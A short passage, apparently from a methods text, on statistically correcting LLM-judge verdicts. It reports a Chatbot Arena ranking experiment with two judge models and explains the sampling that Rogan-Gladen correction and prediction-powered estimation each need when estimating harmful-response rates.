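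Correction can also make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena 100 times, each time using a different random tenth of the labelled comparisons for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected scores reproduced it in 37% of the trials. The improvement must have come from error rates that differed between the ranked models, because a correction with shared rates keeps the raw order. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, correction cut the share of trials that reproduced the human ranking from 86% to 46%, because the estimated error rates were noisy. When 40% of the comparisons were used for calibration, correction raised that share from 61% to 75%.

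The two methods need different labelled samples. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, testers can seek out extra harmful responses if these are typical of the model's harmful responses, because s and f are each rates within one true class. Prediction-powered estimation needs a random sample, or weights that restore the original proportions. If testers filled half the labelled set with harmful responses from a model that is harmful 3% of the time, h would be 50% before the judge-based adjustment, which would not reliably correct it to about 3%.
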